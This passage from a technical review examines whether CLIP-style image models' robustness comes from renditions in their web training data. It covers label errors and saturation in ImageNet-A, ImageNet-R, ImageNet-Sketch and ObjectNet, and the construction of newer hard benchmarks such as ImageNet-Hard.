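They also added renditions to a fixed number of photographs. The more photographs a model was trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on photographs therefore helps a model recognize drawings, and even the model trained on LAION-Natural is far better than chance. But adding a few renditions helped more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

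### Why both results can be right

The similarity experiment removed particular sketches but left most images in that style in the corpus. When the later team ran their classifiers on the corpus pruned against all six test sets, they found that at least 6.4% of it, or 12 million images, were still renditions, compared with 7.9% of LAION-200M before pruning. About three-quarters of the clearly recognisable renditions remained after this pruning, and 84% remained in the corpus pruned against ImageNet-Sketch alone.

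That was easily enough. A random sample of 57 million LAION images contains about 4.5 million renditions by the same strict count, and the model trained on such a sample scored 39.6%.

The true numbers are probably much higher, because the strict threshold misses most renditions. Of the 19,000 LAION images that the researcher labelled by hand, 26% were renditions. If those images were a fair sample, 57 million random images would include about 15 million renditions. This fits the table well, where the random sample and the mixture with 13 million renditions give almost the same accuracy.

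The training images most similar to the test sketches add a few points, and sketches in general add many more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues attributed the 30-point lead over the ImageNet line to the scale and diversity of the training data, but that data still contained millions of drawings, so the result does not show that varied photographs alone would have produced the lead.

### What happens to ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

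Neither experiment reduces the gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Both sets consist almost entirely of photographs, so removing drawings from the training data should matter little. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports that effective robustness on each set of photographs hardly changed between the versions of LAION. The earlier team removed the training images most similar to either set, which also had no clear effect.

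But the gains on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet could also come from a kind of training image that nobody removed. LAION-Natural presumably has many photographs with clutter, small objects and odd viewpoints, which make these two sets hard for a classifier trained on ImageNet. An equivalent experiment would remove all photographs of chairs lying on their sides, mugs seen from below and so on. That would be much harder than removing drawings, because these photographs have no common texture for a classifier to detect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues doubted that ImageNet-A is a separable kind of image. The advantage on these two sets survives both tests, but what in the photographs produces it is still unknown.

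### Sketches of objects seen only in photographs

The similarity filter removed sketches of dogs that were close to a test sketch of a dog, and left most sketches of cats. A model might use photographs to learn what dogs look like and the cat sketches to learn how animals are drawn, then combine the two to recognise a sketched dog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had left open whether CLIP can recognise new combinations of familiar parts in this way, which is called compositional generalisation.

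In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet's photographs, and added other DomainNet styles in different combinations. They kept the total number of training images similar. In one series, they held back the sketches of certain classes and tested the models on them.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the held-back sketches |
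|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 27.1 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, sketches of all DomainNet classes | 44.3 |

The last row is the upper limit, because that model has seen sketches of the tested classes. The best model that hasn't seen them scores 36.9%, which closes 70% of the gap between the photographs-only score and the limit. Training with the four other styles but no sketches closes 43% of it. Those styles include doodles and clip art, which have much in common with sketches, so calling sketches an "unseen style" overstates how new they are to that model.

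Adding sketches of other DomainNet classes slightly lowered accuracy. At test time the model had to choose among all the DomainNet classes, but it had seen sketches of only some of them. Kempf and colleagues suspected that it had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. To test this, they replaced these sketches with ones from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose by about eight points when the other training images were all photographs, and by about nine when they included the other styles.

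The model clearly failed to generalize to doodles. With all the other styles in the training data, it correctly classified 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from classes it had not. Using captions that never mentioned the style did not help. Doodles shared fewer neurons with the other styles, so the model may not have been able to use what it had learned about dogs in other styles to recognize a doodle of a dog.

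Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation explains why CLIP kept most of its accuracy in the similarity experiment. Their best model trained without sketches of the tested classes kept 83% of the upper limit, close to the 89% of original accuracy kept by the CLIP model pruned against ImageNet-Sketch. But the similarity filter removed only sketches above its similarity limit, so the pruned CLIP model may still have learned directly from sketches of the tested classes. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could be involved. Their base datasets had between half a million and ten million images, and they lacked the computing power to repeat the work with LAION-Natural.

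A model could handle new combinations perfectly if its image vectors added up in a simple way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, study representations in which the vector for a combination is the sum of a vector for each part. In that case

$$u_{\text{sketch, dog}}=u_{\text{sketch, cat}}+u_{\text{photo, dog}}-u_{\text{photo, cat}}$$

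because the "cat" and "photo" parts cancel. They prove that, with this structure, two observed combinations for each value are enough to get all the others right.

Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on simple images that varied in two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when the training data included more combinations and more values of each property, but not when it included more images of the same combinations. Pretrained CLIP and DINO models were better than chance on unseen combinations but far from perfect. The tests did not use artistic styles, but if the result carries over to them, adding more photographs would be a poor substitute for adding styles, as the LAION mixtures also indicate.

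*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on natural images that combine concepts never found together in its pretraining data. As its title states, frequency in pretraining predicts how well CLIP does. This must mean the frequency of the individual concepts, since the combinations never occur. A model may therefore handle a new combination of common concepts but fail when the concepts are rare.

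### Weak points in the style experiment

The strict filter used to make LAION-Natural removed ambiguous images and many photographs as well as renditions, so the 22-point loss reflects the removal of all three. The mixtures contain clear renditions but no ambiguous images, and they restore all the lost accuracy. Clear renditions are therefore sufficient, but they may not be necessary. A corpus of photographs and ambiguous images might also do well. The researchers expect images with elements of both kinds to help considerably, but they did not train a model on such a corpus.

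They also did not control which objects appear in each part of LAION. If the filter had removed most pictures of certain objects, accuracy on those classes would have fallen for reasons unrelated to style. This probably explains little of the loss, because accuracy on photographs of the same kinds of objects stayed level.

Scale is a more serious limitation, because all the models were ViT-B/32s trained on at most 57 million images. On most of the rendition sets, the model trained on photographs scored about 0.4 times as high as one trained on an equally large random sample, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 and 57 million images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* takes the steady ratio as a reason to expect the same at larger scales. However, the tested range covers only a factor of 14, and PE-Core's 5.4 billion images are 95 times the largest training set tested.

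The ratio is very unlikely to stay at 0.4 for the strongest models. PE-Core scores 96.5% on ImageNet-R, and 0.4 times that is 39%, slightly less than a ResNet-101 scores. A model of PE-Core's size trained on billions of varied photographs would probably beat a ResNet-101 even if it had never seen a drawing. Models trained with renditions also have little room to improve as they approach 100%, so models trained without them could catch up. Renditions probably have a large effect on today's best scores, but these experiments don't measure its size.

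Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make an already trained CLIP ViT-B/32 forget DomainNet images without retraining it from scratch. They attached a small classifier to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, and trained CLIP's image encoder to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, they continued ordinary training on about 595,000 captioned web images to preserve the model's other abilities. A control model received only the ordinary training.

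| Test | Original model | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9 | 57.2 | 45.5 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5 | 80.7 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet | 54.2 | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 59.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3 | 31.5 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 26.2 | 19.0 | 18.2 |

Unlearning lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on DomainNet's sketches but by only 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy also fell on DomainNet's photographs, and by 3.2 points on ImageNet. The procedure seems to have hurt the model's performance on DomainNet as a whole more than its general ability to recognize drawings. Son and colleagues call the unlearned model an approximation of one that never saw these styles, but the approximation is poor for sketches, so the small drop on ImageNet-Sketch is not good evidence against the retraining result.

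*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) splits the test images in five widely used benchmarks into "In-Pretraining" and "Out-of-Pretraining" parts, according to how well each image and its label already match in the pretrained model. This takes almost no compute compared with retraining. But a poor match doesn't prove that similar images were missing from the training data, because the image may be hard or its label may be wrong.

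### Whether training on sketches is a flaw or a remedy

ImageNet's collectors tried to keep drawings out, so a high score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch showed that an ImageNet classifier could apply what it had learned from photographs to a style it had hardly seen. A high score doesn't show this for CLIP, because its training data include millions of renditions. Comparing CLIP with a ResNet on these two sets is therefore a flawed way to assess generalisation.

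Someone who needs to classify drawings benefits from the same training data. Swapping fewer than a quarter of the photographs for renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Most of the robustness techniques that Taori and colleagues examined achieved nothing comparable. Withholding drawings from a commercial model to make its benchmark scores easier to interpret would make little sense.

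*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* justifies its interest in unseen styles partly by noting that people can interpret very abstract drawings. But people see many drawings, starting with picture books in early childhood. A model trained only on photographs is useful for research, but it lacks that experience. A fairer comparison might use a style that is new to both people and the model.

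This remedy is limited because developers can only add styles they know about and can find. Web scraping collected huge numbers of cartoons and sketches without anyone looking for them, but it may collect far fewer images from an unusual sensor or of a specialised kind of technical diagram. Kempf and colleagues' results for doodles suggest that when a new style differs that much from the others, examples from a handful of classes may not be enough, and developers may need examples of nearly every class.

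## Label errors, human accuracy and the remaining room for improvement

The error rates of the best zero-shot models range from 3.4% on ImageNet-R to 22.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. Some of these errors are real mistakes, and others are correct answers on mislabeled images. A benchmark is saturated when label errors and noise account for most of the remaining errors, because a better model then has little room to score higher. We can judge how close a test set is to saturation by comparing the best score with the sampling error, the share of wrong labels and human accuracy.

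### Sampling error

PE-Core's accuracy on ImageNet-A would have been slightly different if the set's creators had happened to pick another 7,500 photographs of the same kind. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the 95% interval is approximately

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.926$ and $n=7{,}500$, the margin is 0.6 points, so the interval runs from 92.0% to 93.2%. The other three sets are larger, and their margins at the best scores are between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

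When two models are tested on the same $n$ photographs, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the $m$ photographs that exactly one of them gets right, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{m}/n$. PE-Core leads SigLIP 2 by 2.1 points on ImageNet-A. If the two models made mistakes independently, $m$ would be about 1,160 and the 95% margin of error 0.9 points. Shared mistakes would make both smaller, so sampling error can't explain this lead. Sampling error is also one of the smaller uncertainties, since a change of testing procedure alone seems to have moved the mid-sized PE-Core's score by about a point.

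### What wrong labels cost a model

Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels is wrong and that a model answers correctly on every image with a correct label. If it also happens to reproduce a share $g$ of the wrong labels, its score is

$$s=(1-e)+e\,g$$

With 6% wrong labels and $g=0$, the ceiling is 94%. Any model above that ceiling must be reproducing some of the wrong labels.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, provide data for checking how often this happens. They trained seven annotators to re-annotate all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, drawing a box around every object that stands out at first viewing. The annotators could consult suggestions from several models, and they revised the class definitions when the old ones did not fit the pictures. About 12% of the original labels turned out to be wrong, including the labels on the 3.8% of images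 that show no ImageNet class. A third of the images show more than one class.

Among the images with at least one ImageNet class, 8.6% had a wrong original label. EVA-02, a vision transformer with supervised training on ImageNet, matched the original label on 91.3% of all images in this group. But only 88.5% of the group were both correctly labelled and correctly classified by EVA-02, so it must have reproduced at least a third of the wrong labels. The same calculation for the largest SigLIP 2, used zero-shot, gives at least a seventh. Wrong labels therefore lower the maximum achievable score by less than their number suggests, especially for models trained on ImageNet.

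Estimates of $e$ also vary with the method. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first reported about 6% for ImageNet, based on images that an algorithm flagged and crowd workers then checked. Experts also reviewed a sample of the unflagged images and judged around 16% of them mislabelled, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%.

### The audit of the four shifted sets

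Nobody has re-annotated the four shifted sets in the same way. Volkov and colleagues instead estimated the label errors in these sets using OpenAI's multimodal chat model GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, two models whose mistakes had shown little correlation. They kept only the images on which both models agreed and counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label.

Some of those contradictions are joint mistakes by the models. To estimate how many, Volkov and colleagues repeated the procedure on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, where the new annotations show whether an agreed answer is right. They subtracted the error rate found there and multiplied the difference by the number of images on which the models agreed. For ImageNet-A this gives

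$$(0.1480-0.0257)\times 3{,}541\approx 433$$

or 5.8% of the 7,500 photographs.

| Test set | Images with an agreed answer | Agreed answer contradicts the label | Agreed answer wrong on re-annotated ImageNet | Wrong labels, at least | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
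| ObjectNet | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 | 2.3% |

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the method does not detect label errors in images on which the models disagree. These images make up more than half of ImageNet-A.

### Whether the bounds are really lower bounds

The subtraction assumes that, when the two models agree, they are wrong equally often on ImageNet and on the shifted set. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators chose its photographs because a classifier failed on them. A misleading background can lead both models to the same wrong answer. If the agreed answers on correctly labelled photographs were wrong twice as often as on ImageNet, the bound would fall from 433 to 342. It would fall to zero if they were wrong 5.8 times as often.

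*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) offers a way to judge what increase is realistic. Guo selected the ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of 66 supervised classifiers got wrong, then kept the 444 that two independent re-annotations confirm as showing only the labelled class. On these, 36 other models, all zero-shot or pretrained on large datasets, averaged 44% accuracy, compared with 79% on the whole validation set, so their error rate was about 2.7 times as high on these correctly labelled images. Applying the same factor to the agreed answers would leave about 280 wrong labels in ImageNet-A, or 3.7%. This is only an illustration, because Guo's selection is harsher than ImageNet-A's and single models may behave differently from agreeing pairs.

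The comparison also scores images with several objects differently across datasets. On re-annotated ImageNet, an answer that both models give counts as right if it names any of the annotated objects, but each image in the shifted sets has only one label. If an ObjectNet photograph shows a mug on a desk and both models answer "desk", the method records a contradiction even though the label "mug" is correct. This matters most for ObjectNet, whose photographs come from people's homes.

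The bounds for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R may also overstate how much wrong labels lower the published scores. The 4.99% for ImageNet-R corresponds to about 1,129 contradictions, but SigLIP 2's published accuracy of 96.6% implies only about 1,020 errors on the entire set. Volkov and colleagues must therefore have scored the model differently, most likely by letting it choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 200. If so, some of the contradictions name classes that a model can't choose in the standard test.

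### A blind check of ImageNet-A

Guo's main finding is that keeping the images that models get wrong also keeps the ones with wrong labels, so a filtered set is likely to contain many label errors. According to the Volkov team's annotations, 11.1% of labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, compared with 28% among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassifies and 61% among those that all 66 supervised classifiers misclassify. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's filter to validation images of its 200 classes, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24%.

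ImageNet-A's photographs were also selected by hand, which seems to have removed most of the wrong labels. Guo asked one volunteer to judge 200 of the photographs without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer marked 60 as unclear and called 14 of the other 140 labels wrong (10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 16%). Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged a sample of 600, and both called the label wrong for 4.0%.

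Guo concludes that the AI judges miss most of the errors, since they jointly flagged only one of the 14 labels the volunteer marked wrong. In a test with known answers, the volunteer had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but never called a correct one wrong. However, that test included only 15 correct labels, on ordinary ImageNet images. That is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 20%, and false alarms are more likely on photographs where the object is hard to make out. Some of the labels the volunteer marked wrong may therefore be correct labels on hard photographs.

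PE-Core's accuracy doesn't rule out a label error rate of 10% on ImageNet-A. Its answers differ from the recorded labels on 7.4% of the images, so if 10% of the labels were wrong, it would have to reproduce at least a quarter of the wrong ones. This is quite possible, given how often EVA-02 and SigLIP 2 reproduce wrong labels on ImageNet. Restricting answers to ImageNet-A's 200 classes makes it more likely, because a model that can't choose the true class may well choose the recorded one. For 17 of the 24 photographs that both AI judges flagged, the class they proposed was outside those 200.

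The evidence suggests that between 4% and 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong. If so, wrong labels could explain more than half of PE-Core's errors, and perhaps nearly all of them.

### Renditions inside ImageNet

The new annotations also make it possible to test models on renditions without using ImageNet-R. ImageNet's validation set includes toys, drawings and sculptures, even though the original instructions were to collect only photographs. Volkov and colleagues marked these as renditions and compared accuracy on the 410 that show a single class with accuracy on all single-class images.

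| Model | All single-class images | Renditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2, supervised | 88.8 | 79.0 | −9.8 |
| DINOv3 | 89.0 | 81.7 | −7.3 |
| EVA-02, supervised | 91.5 | 87.3 | −4.2 |
| SigLIP 2, largest, zero-shot | 89.7 | 85.9 | −3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 75.6 | −2.3 |

All ten models in their comparison do worse on renditions. With only 410 images, the margins of error are three to four points, so GPT-5.4's drop could be due to chance, but DINOv3's almost certainly isn't. Part of each drop may also come from differences between classes, because some classes have many renditions (every triceratops image in the dataset is a rendition) and others have hardly any.

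Volkov and colleagues take the smaller drops as a sign that training with language helps models recognise stylised objects. The comparison with DINOv3 is weak evidence for this, because they used it to classify each image by finding the 11 most similar labelled images. If those came from ImageNet's training set, few would have been drawings. GPT-5.4 has the smallest drop but is also the least accurate of the five on renditions, so a small gap is again a poor guide to ability.

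SigLIP 2 gets 96.6% on ImageNet-R, with almost no measurable gap, but 85.9% on ImageNet's own renditions when scored with corrected labels and all 1,000 classes. The high score on ImageNet-R therefore depends partly on its 200 easily distinguished classes, and a larger set of renditions with more classes could still separate strong models.

### How well people do on ObjectNet

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured human accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet under the same conditions. They took 2,500 images from each dataset, in 50 household classes that the two share, and cropped each image around the object. Viewers saw an image for one of six durations, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, which was followed by a pattern that interrupts visual processing. They then chose one of the 50 class names, with no time limit. Seven people saw each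 image at each duration, which gave 200,382 judgements on the 4,771 images that remained after the researchers removed faulty ones.

People in the laboratory were nearly 100% accurate when they had 10 seconds to view each image. Online workers scored about ten points lower, which Mayo and colleagues attribute mainly to distraction. People were almost equally accurate on ImageNet and ObjectNet, so the unusual angles and backgrounds that reduce classifiers' accuracy don't seem to hinder people.

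This human score is not directly comparable with PE-Core's 88.2%, because PE-Core chose among 113 classes and saw whole photographs, while the viewers chose among 50 classes that the researchers had picked to be dissimilar, and didn't have to find the object. *ObjectNet Dataset* reports that the classifiers of 2020 improved by around 20% to 30% when given isolated objects instead of full scenes. It also shows examples that people find extremely hard to recognise, including a tennis racket. The human score comes from a laboratory test of 12 people on 200 images, half of them from ObjectNet. It is good evidence that people can recognise nearly all the objects once someone has pointed them out, but human accuracy on the usual ObjectNet test is probably lower.

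The study's main measure is minimum viewing time, the shortest duration at which at least half the viewers recognise the object. Most images in both sets need only a brief flash, and Mayo and colleagues estimate that these easy images account for nearly 90% of models' measured performance. On images that needed longer viewing, laboratory viewers' accuracy barely fell, while most models' accuracy fell sharply. In most model families, larger versions did better on the easy images but hardly improved on the hard ones. CLIP was the exception, as its ObjectNet gap shrank on both easy and hard images. The study predates PE-Core and SigLIP 2, so it can't show whether they continue that trend. Their deficit could be much larger on the hardest photographs than it is on average.

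Human accuracy is a less useful comparison for ImageNet-A than for ObjectNet. The two people who labelled photographs derived from ImageNet-A for Li and colleagues both scored below 80%, well short of PE-Core's accuracy on the full set. Near-perfect human accuracy on ObjectNet depends on everyone knowing everyday objects such as mugs and hammers, but many ImageNet-A classes are animals, and people can't name a species they have never learned.

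### Reviewing every remaining mistake

Examining all of a strong model's errors is a more reliable way to find out what it still gets wrong. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues did this in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) for a three-billion-parameter vision transformer with 89.5% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. They used 20,000 validation images for which earlier researchers had recorded every acceptable label. The model made 676 apparent mistakes even when any of those labels counted as correct.

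Five reviewers examined each of the 676 apparent mistakes and discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They searched the web when the picture alone was not enough. In one case, they used a bridge in the background to identify the city, then checked pictures of that city's taxis to confirm that a yellow car was a "taxi cab", as the model had answered. Of the apparent mistakes, 298 turned out to be correct, unclear or the result of a faulty label, and the other 378 were real mistakes.

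About 41% of the real mistakes were "major", meaning a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Most of the rest were confusions between similar classes. The review is evidence that the labels greatly understated the model's accuracy and that the model still made mistakes people would not.

Vasudevan and colleagues also compared models with the best human labeller from an earlier study, on 1,000 images with the updated labels. The human got 97.4% right. The large vision transformer got 97.8%, and Greedy Soups, a model whose weights are an average of several fine-tuned networks, got 98.6%. The human was slightly ahead of Greedy Soups on objects (99.0% against 98.8%) but well behind it on plants and animals (95.4% against 98.4%).

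A similar review would be practical for ImageNet-A, because PE-Core makes about 555 errors on it, fewer than the 676 that the five reviewers examined. About 120 of those errors would be real mistakes if all 433 wrong labels found by the audit caused errors, and about 275 would be if only 280 did. The review would determine the actual number. It would miss wrong labels that PE-Core happens to reproduce, but those don't lower its score.

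### Room left in each set

The last column below subtracts the Volkov team's estimate from the best model's errors. This assumes that the estimate is right and that the model reproduces none of the wrong labels. The model makes more real mistakes than the column shows if it reproduces some wrong labels or the estimate is too high, and fewer if the audit missed some wrong labels.

| Test set | Best score | 95% margin | Errors | Wrong labels | Errors left |
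|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 96.6 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 92.6 | 0.6 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| ObjectNet | 88.2 | 0.5 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 77.6 | 0.4 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 16.8 |

**ImageNet-R** can no longer separate the strongest models. The scores of CoCa, SigLIP 2 and PE-Core differ by less than the sampling error. Wrong labels may account for only about half of the remaining errors, so the models probably still make some real mistakes. But a perfect model would score only about two or three points higher, and differences in prompts and testing procedure could hide much of that gain. The set is still useful for testing small models, which are far less accurate.

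**ImageNet-A** is close to saturation. It can still separate models with large differences in accuracy, such as PE-Core and IronViT. The largest PE-Core leads SigLIP 2 by two points, which is more than sampling error but less than the uncertainty about the labels. A model that reproduces more of the wrong labels could score higher without recognising any more objects. Until someone checks the labels by hand, a gain from 92% to 94% would be hard to interpret.

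**ObjectNet** still has the clearest room for improvement. The best model makes five times as many errors as there are wrong labels by the audit's estimate, and people recognise nearly all the objects in cropped images. The labels should also be unusually reliable, because each photographer knew which object to photograph. Some of the remaining errors probably come from models naming the wrong object in photographs that show several, and a few objects may be unrecognisable from the photograph alone. Guo's volunteer judged 32 ObjectNet photographs that a CLIP model had misclassified in all 324 crops, and called 66% of the labels wrong. Given how the photographs were taken, many of these are more likely to be unrecognisable objects than wrong labels. The highest achievable accuracy is therefore somewhat below 100%, but probably well above 88%.

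**ImageNet-Sketch** has the most errors left, and wrong labels don't explain why scores have stalled below 78% since 2022. The audit's estimate of wrong labels would account for a quarter of the best model's errors. Even if the 8.6% excess of contradictions in the agreed images applied to the whole set, wrong labels would account for less than two-fifths. Guo's volunteer found a similar share of wrong labels, 34%, among 96 sketches that the same CLIP model had misclassified in every crop. The set is not saturated, but some of the other errors may be unavoidable, because a rough black-and-white drawing of a terrier may not show which of ImageNet's many terrier breeds it depicts. Neither the audit nor the human studies measure how many sketches lack the necessary detail, but researchers could find out by asking people who know the breeds to label a sample.

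## New image tests built to be hard for web-trained models

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R were designed for classifiers trained on ImageNet, and they leave little room for better models to score higher. Between 2023 and 2025, four teams built tests aimed at models trained on web images.

| Test | Images | Classes covered | Models used in building it | A high score at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Hard | 10,980 | 1,000 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 39.0 (EfficientNet-L2) |
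| ImageNet-D | 4,835 | 113 | three CLIP models and a ResNet-50 | 22.0 (CLIP ResNet-101) |
| CounterAnimal, hard group | 5,926 | 45 | CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M | 80.6 (a CLIP ViT-L/14) |
| LAION-C | about 131,000 | 16 | a ViT-B, to help set the difficulty | 67.5 (EVA-G) |

The ImageNet-D entry leaves out chat models, which took an easier version of the test.

### The zoom study behind ImageNet-Hard

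Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, began by asking how many of a classifier's errors come from poor framing. They resized each test image to 36 sizes, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels. At each size they took nine crops, centred on the cells of a three-by-three grid, for a total of 324 views per image. They counted an image as classifiable if a network classified at least one view correctly.

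With all 324 views, a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet could classify 98.91% of ImageNet's validation images, compared with 82.59% from the standard single view. Both figures accept either the original label or a later corrected one. Picking the right view requires knowing the right answer, so the higher figure can't be achieved in practice. Trying many views also produces some correct answers by chance. Naming 324 different classes at random would include the right one 32.4% of the time on ImageNet, and always on ImageNet-A, which has only 200 classes. The results for the 36 most useful views are therefore easier to interpret.

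| Network | Views | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 61.8 | 1.8 | 21.1 | 14.2 | 10.1 |
| AlexNet (2012) | 36 | 89.7 | 31.4 | 47.0 | 49.2 | 24.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 83.0 | 0.2 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 36 | 97.4 | 55.7 | 61.4 | 69.6 | 41.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 87.7 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 36 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 89.6 | 83.8 |
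| Random guesses, all different | 36 | 3.6 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 3.6 |

On ImageNet, AlexNet with the best of 36 views of each image beats ResNet-50 with one view. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may have come from networks learning which part of an image to use, rather than from representing it better. That can't explain CLIP's lead on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where ResNet-50 does worse with 36 views than CLIP does with one.

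A method without access to the correct labels also recovers only a little of the potential gain. MEMO adjusts a network's weights for each test image to make its predictions on several altered views consistent and confident. With random close-ups as the altered views, three ResNet-50s averaged 39.5% accuracy over ImageNet and the four shifted sets, up from 36.8%.

The study also found that objects in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet tend to be in the middle of the picture. With views taken only around the centre, ResNet-50 could classify 46.5% of ImageNet-A, compared with 21% to 28% for views around any other grid position. On ImageNet, the differences were only one or two points. In ObjectNet, moving the crop sideways lowered the share it could classify by about seven points, and moving it up or down lowered it by about 20. This fits Taesiri and colleagues' explanation that people took the photographs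 on phones, mostly in portrait format, so the top and bottom are far from the object.

Enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and keeping only the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Some of that increase arises because the dataset's images were selected for being ones a ResNet-50 got wrong. But the accuracy of ViT-B/32, which was not used in the selection, also rose from 9.6% to 24.7%. Zooming in on the centre did not help CLIP, which seems to rely on some of the object's surroundings.

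*Corner Cases* (2025) introduces Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, a dataset that tests classifiers by varying the object's size, position and background. One version places animals that classifiers recognise mainly from the animal itself, such as a Chihuahua or a box turtle, on backgrounds from classes that classifiers recognise mainly from the surroundings, such as canoes and volleyballs.

### Images that no zoom setting rescues

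Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from the images that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 views. They found 13,925 such images by searching ImageNet's validation set, ImageNet-V2, the four shifted sets, and copies of ImageNet's photographs with added noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness or zoom blur. They removed 295 that were obviously unusable, such as an entirely black picture labelled "great white shark". They then asked 41 students to check 3,133 doubtful images and dropped 2,280 of them. Finally, they removed 370 images from classes with nearly identical meanings, such as "tub" and "bathtub".

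ImageNet-Hard probably contains many sketches because of how its images were selected. CLIP misclassified every view of 11% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, or about 5,600, but of only about 120 from ImageNet-A and 240 from ImageNet-R. At those rates, sketches made up around 40% of the images before cleaning. A low score on ImageNet-Hard may therefore partly reflect drawings too rough to identify.

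| Model | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI, larger input | 2.0 |
| AlexNet | 7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.7 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 15.6 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 15.9 |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 18.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 800-pixel input | 39.0 |

AlexNet beats OpenAI's CLIP here, plainly because the images were chosen by one model's errors. OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, which has the same design as the model used for filtering but was trained differently, scores almost 14 points higher. Even so, all 68 OpenCLIP models that the team tested scored below 16%, about level with a ResNet-50 that they beat easily on the older sets. The filter therefore seems to lower scores for the whole CLIP family, as well as for the model used for filtering.

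EfficientNet-L2 belongs to a different model family, so its score is better evidence about the images, and it still gets 61% of them wrong. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are noisy. Even if every noisy label accounted for one of the model's errors, it would still be wrong on about 46% of the images. The true share of bad labels could be much higher, given how many labels Guo's volunteer rejected among images that a CLIP model got wrong in every crop.

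The team sorted EfficientNet-L2's mistakes by giving the language model GPT-3.5 the recorded class and the predicted class for each one. GPT-3.5 classified 39.4% of the pairs as related, like "bucket" and "barrel", and 60.6% as unrelated, like "llama" and "plectrum". The second figure probably overstates how many of the errors are absurd, because GPT-3.5 was given only the two names. If a photograph showed both a tray and a quill, predicting one when the other was the recorded class would count as an unrelated error.

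These scores date from 2023, before SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, so they are weak evidence of how hard the set is for the best current encoders.

### Generated pictures that four models miss

*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses Stable Diffusion to make pictures that are hard to find on the web, such as a bench in a swimming pool. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates an image from a written description by starting with noise and removing it step by step. The paper combines each of the 113 classes shared by ImageNet and ObjectNet with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials.

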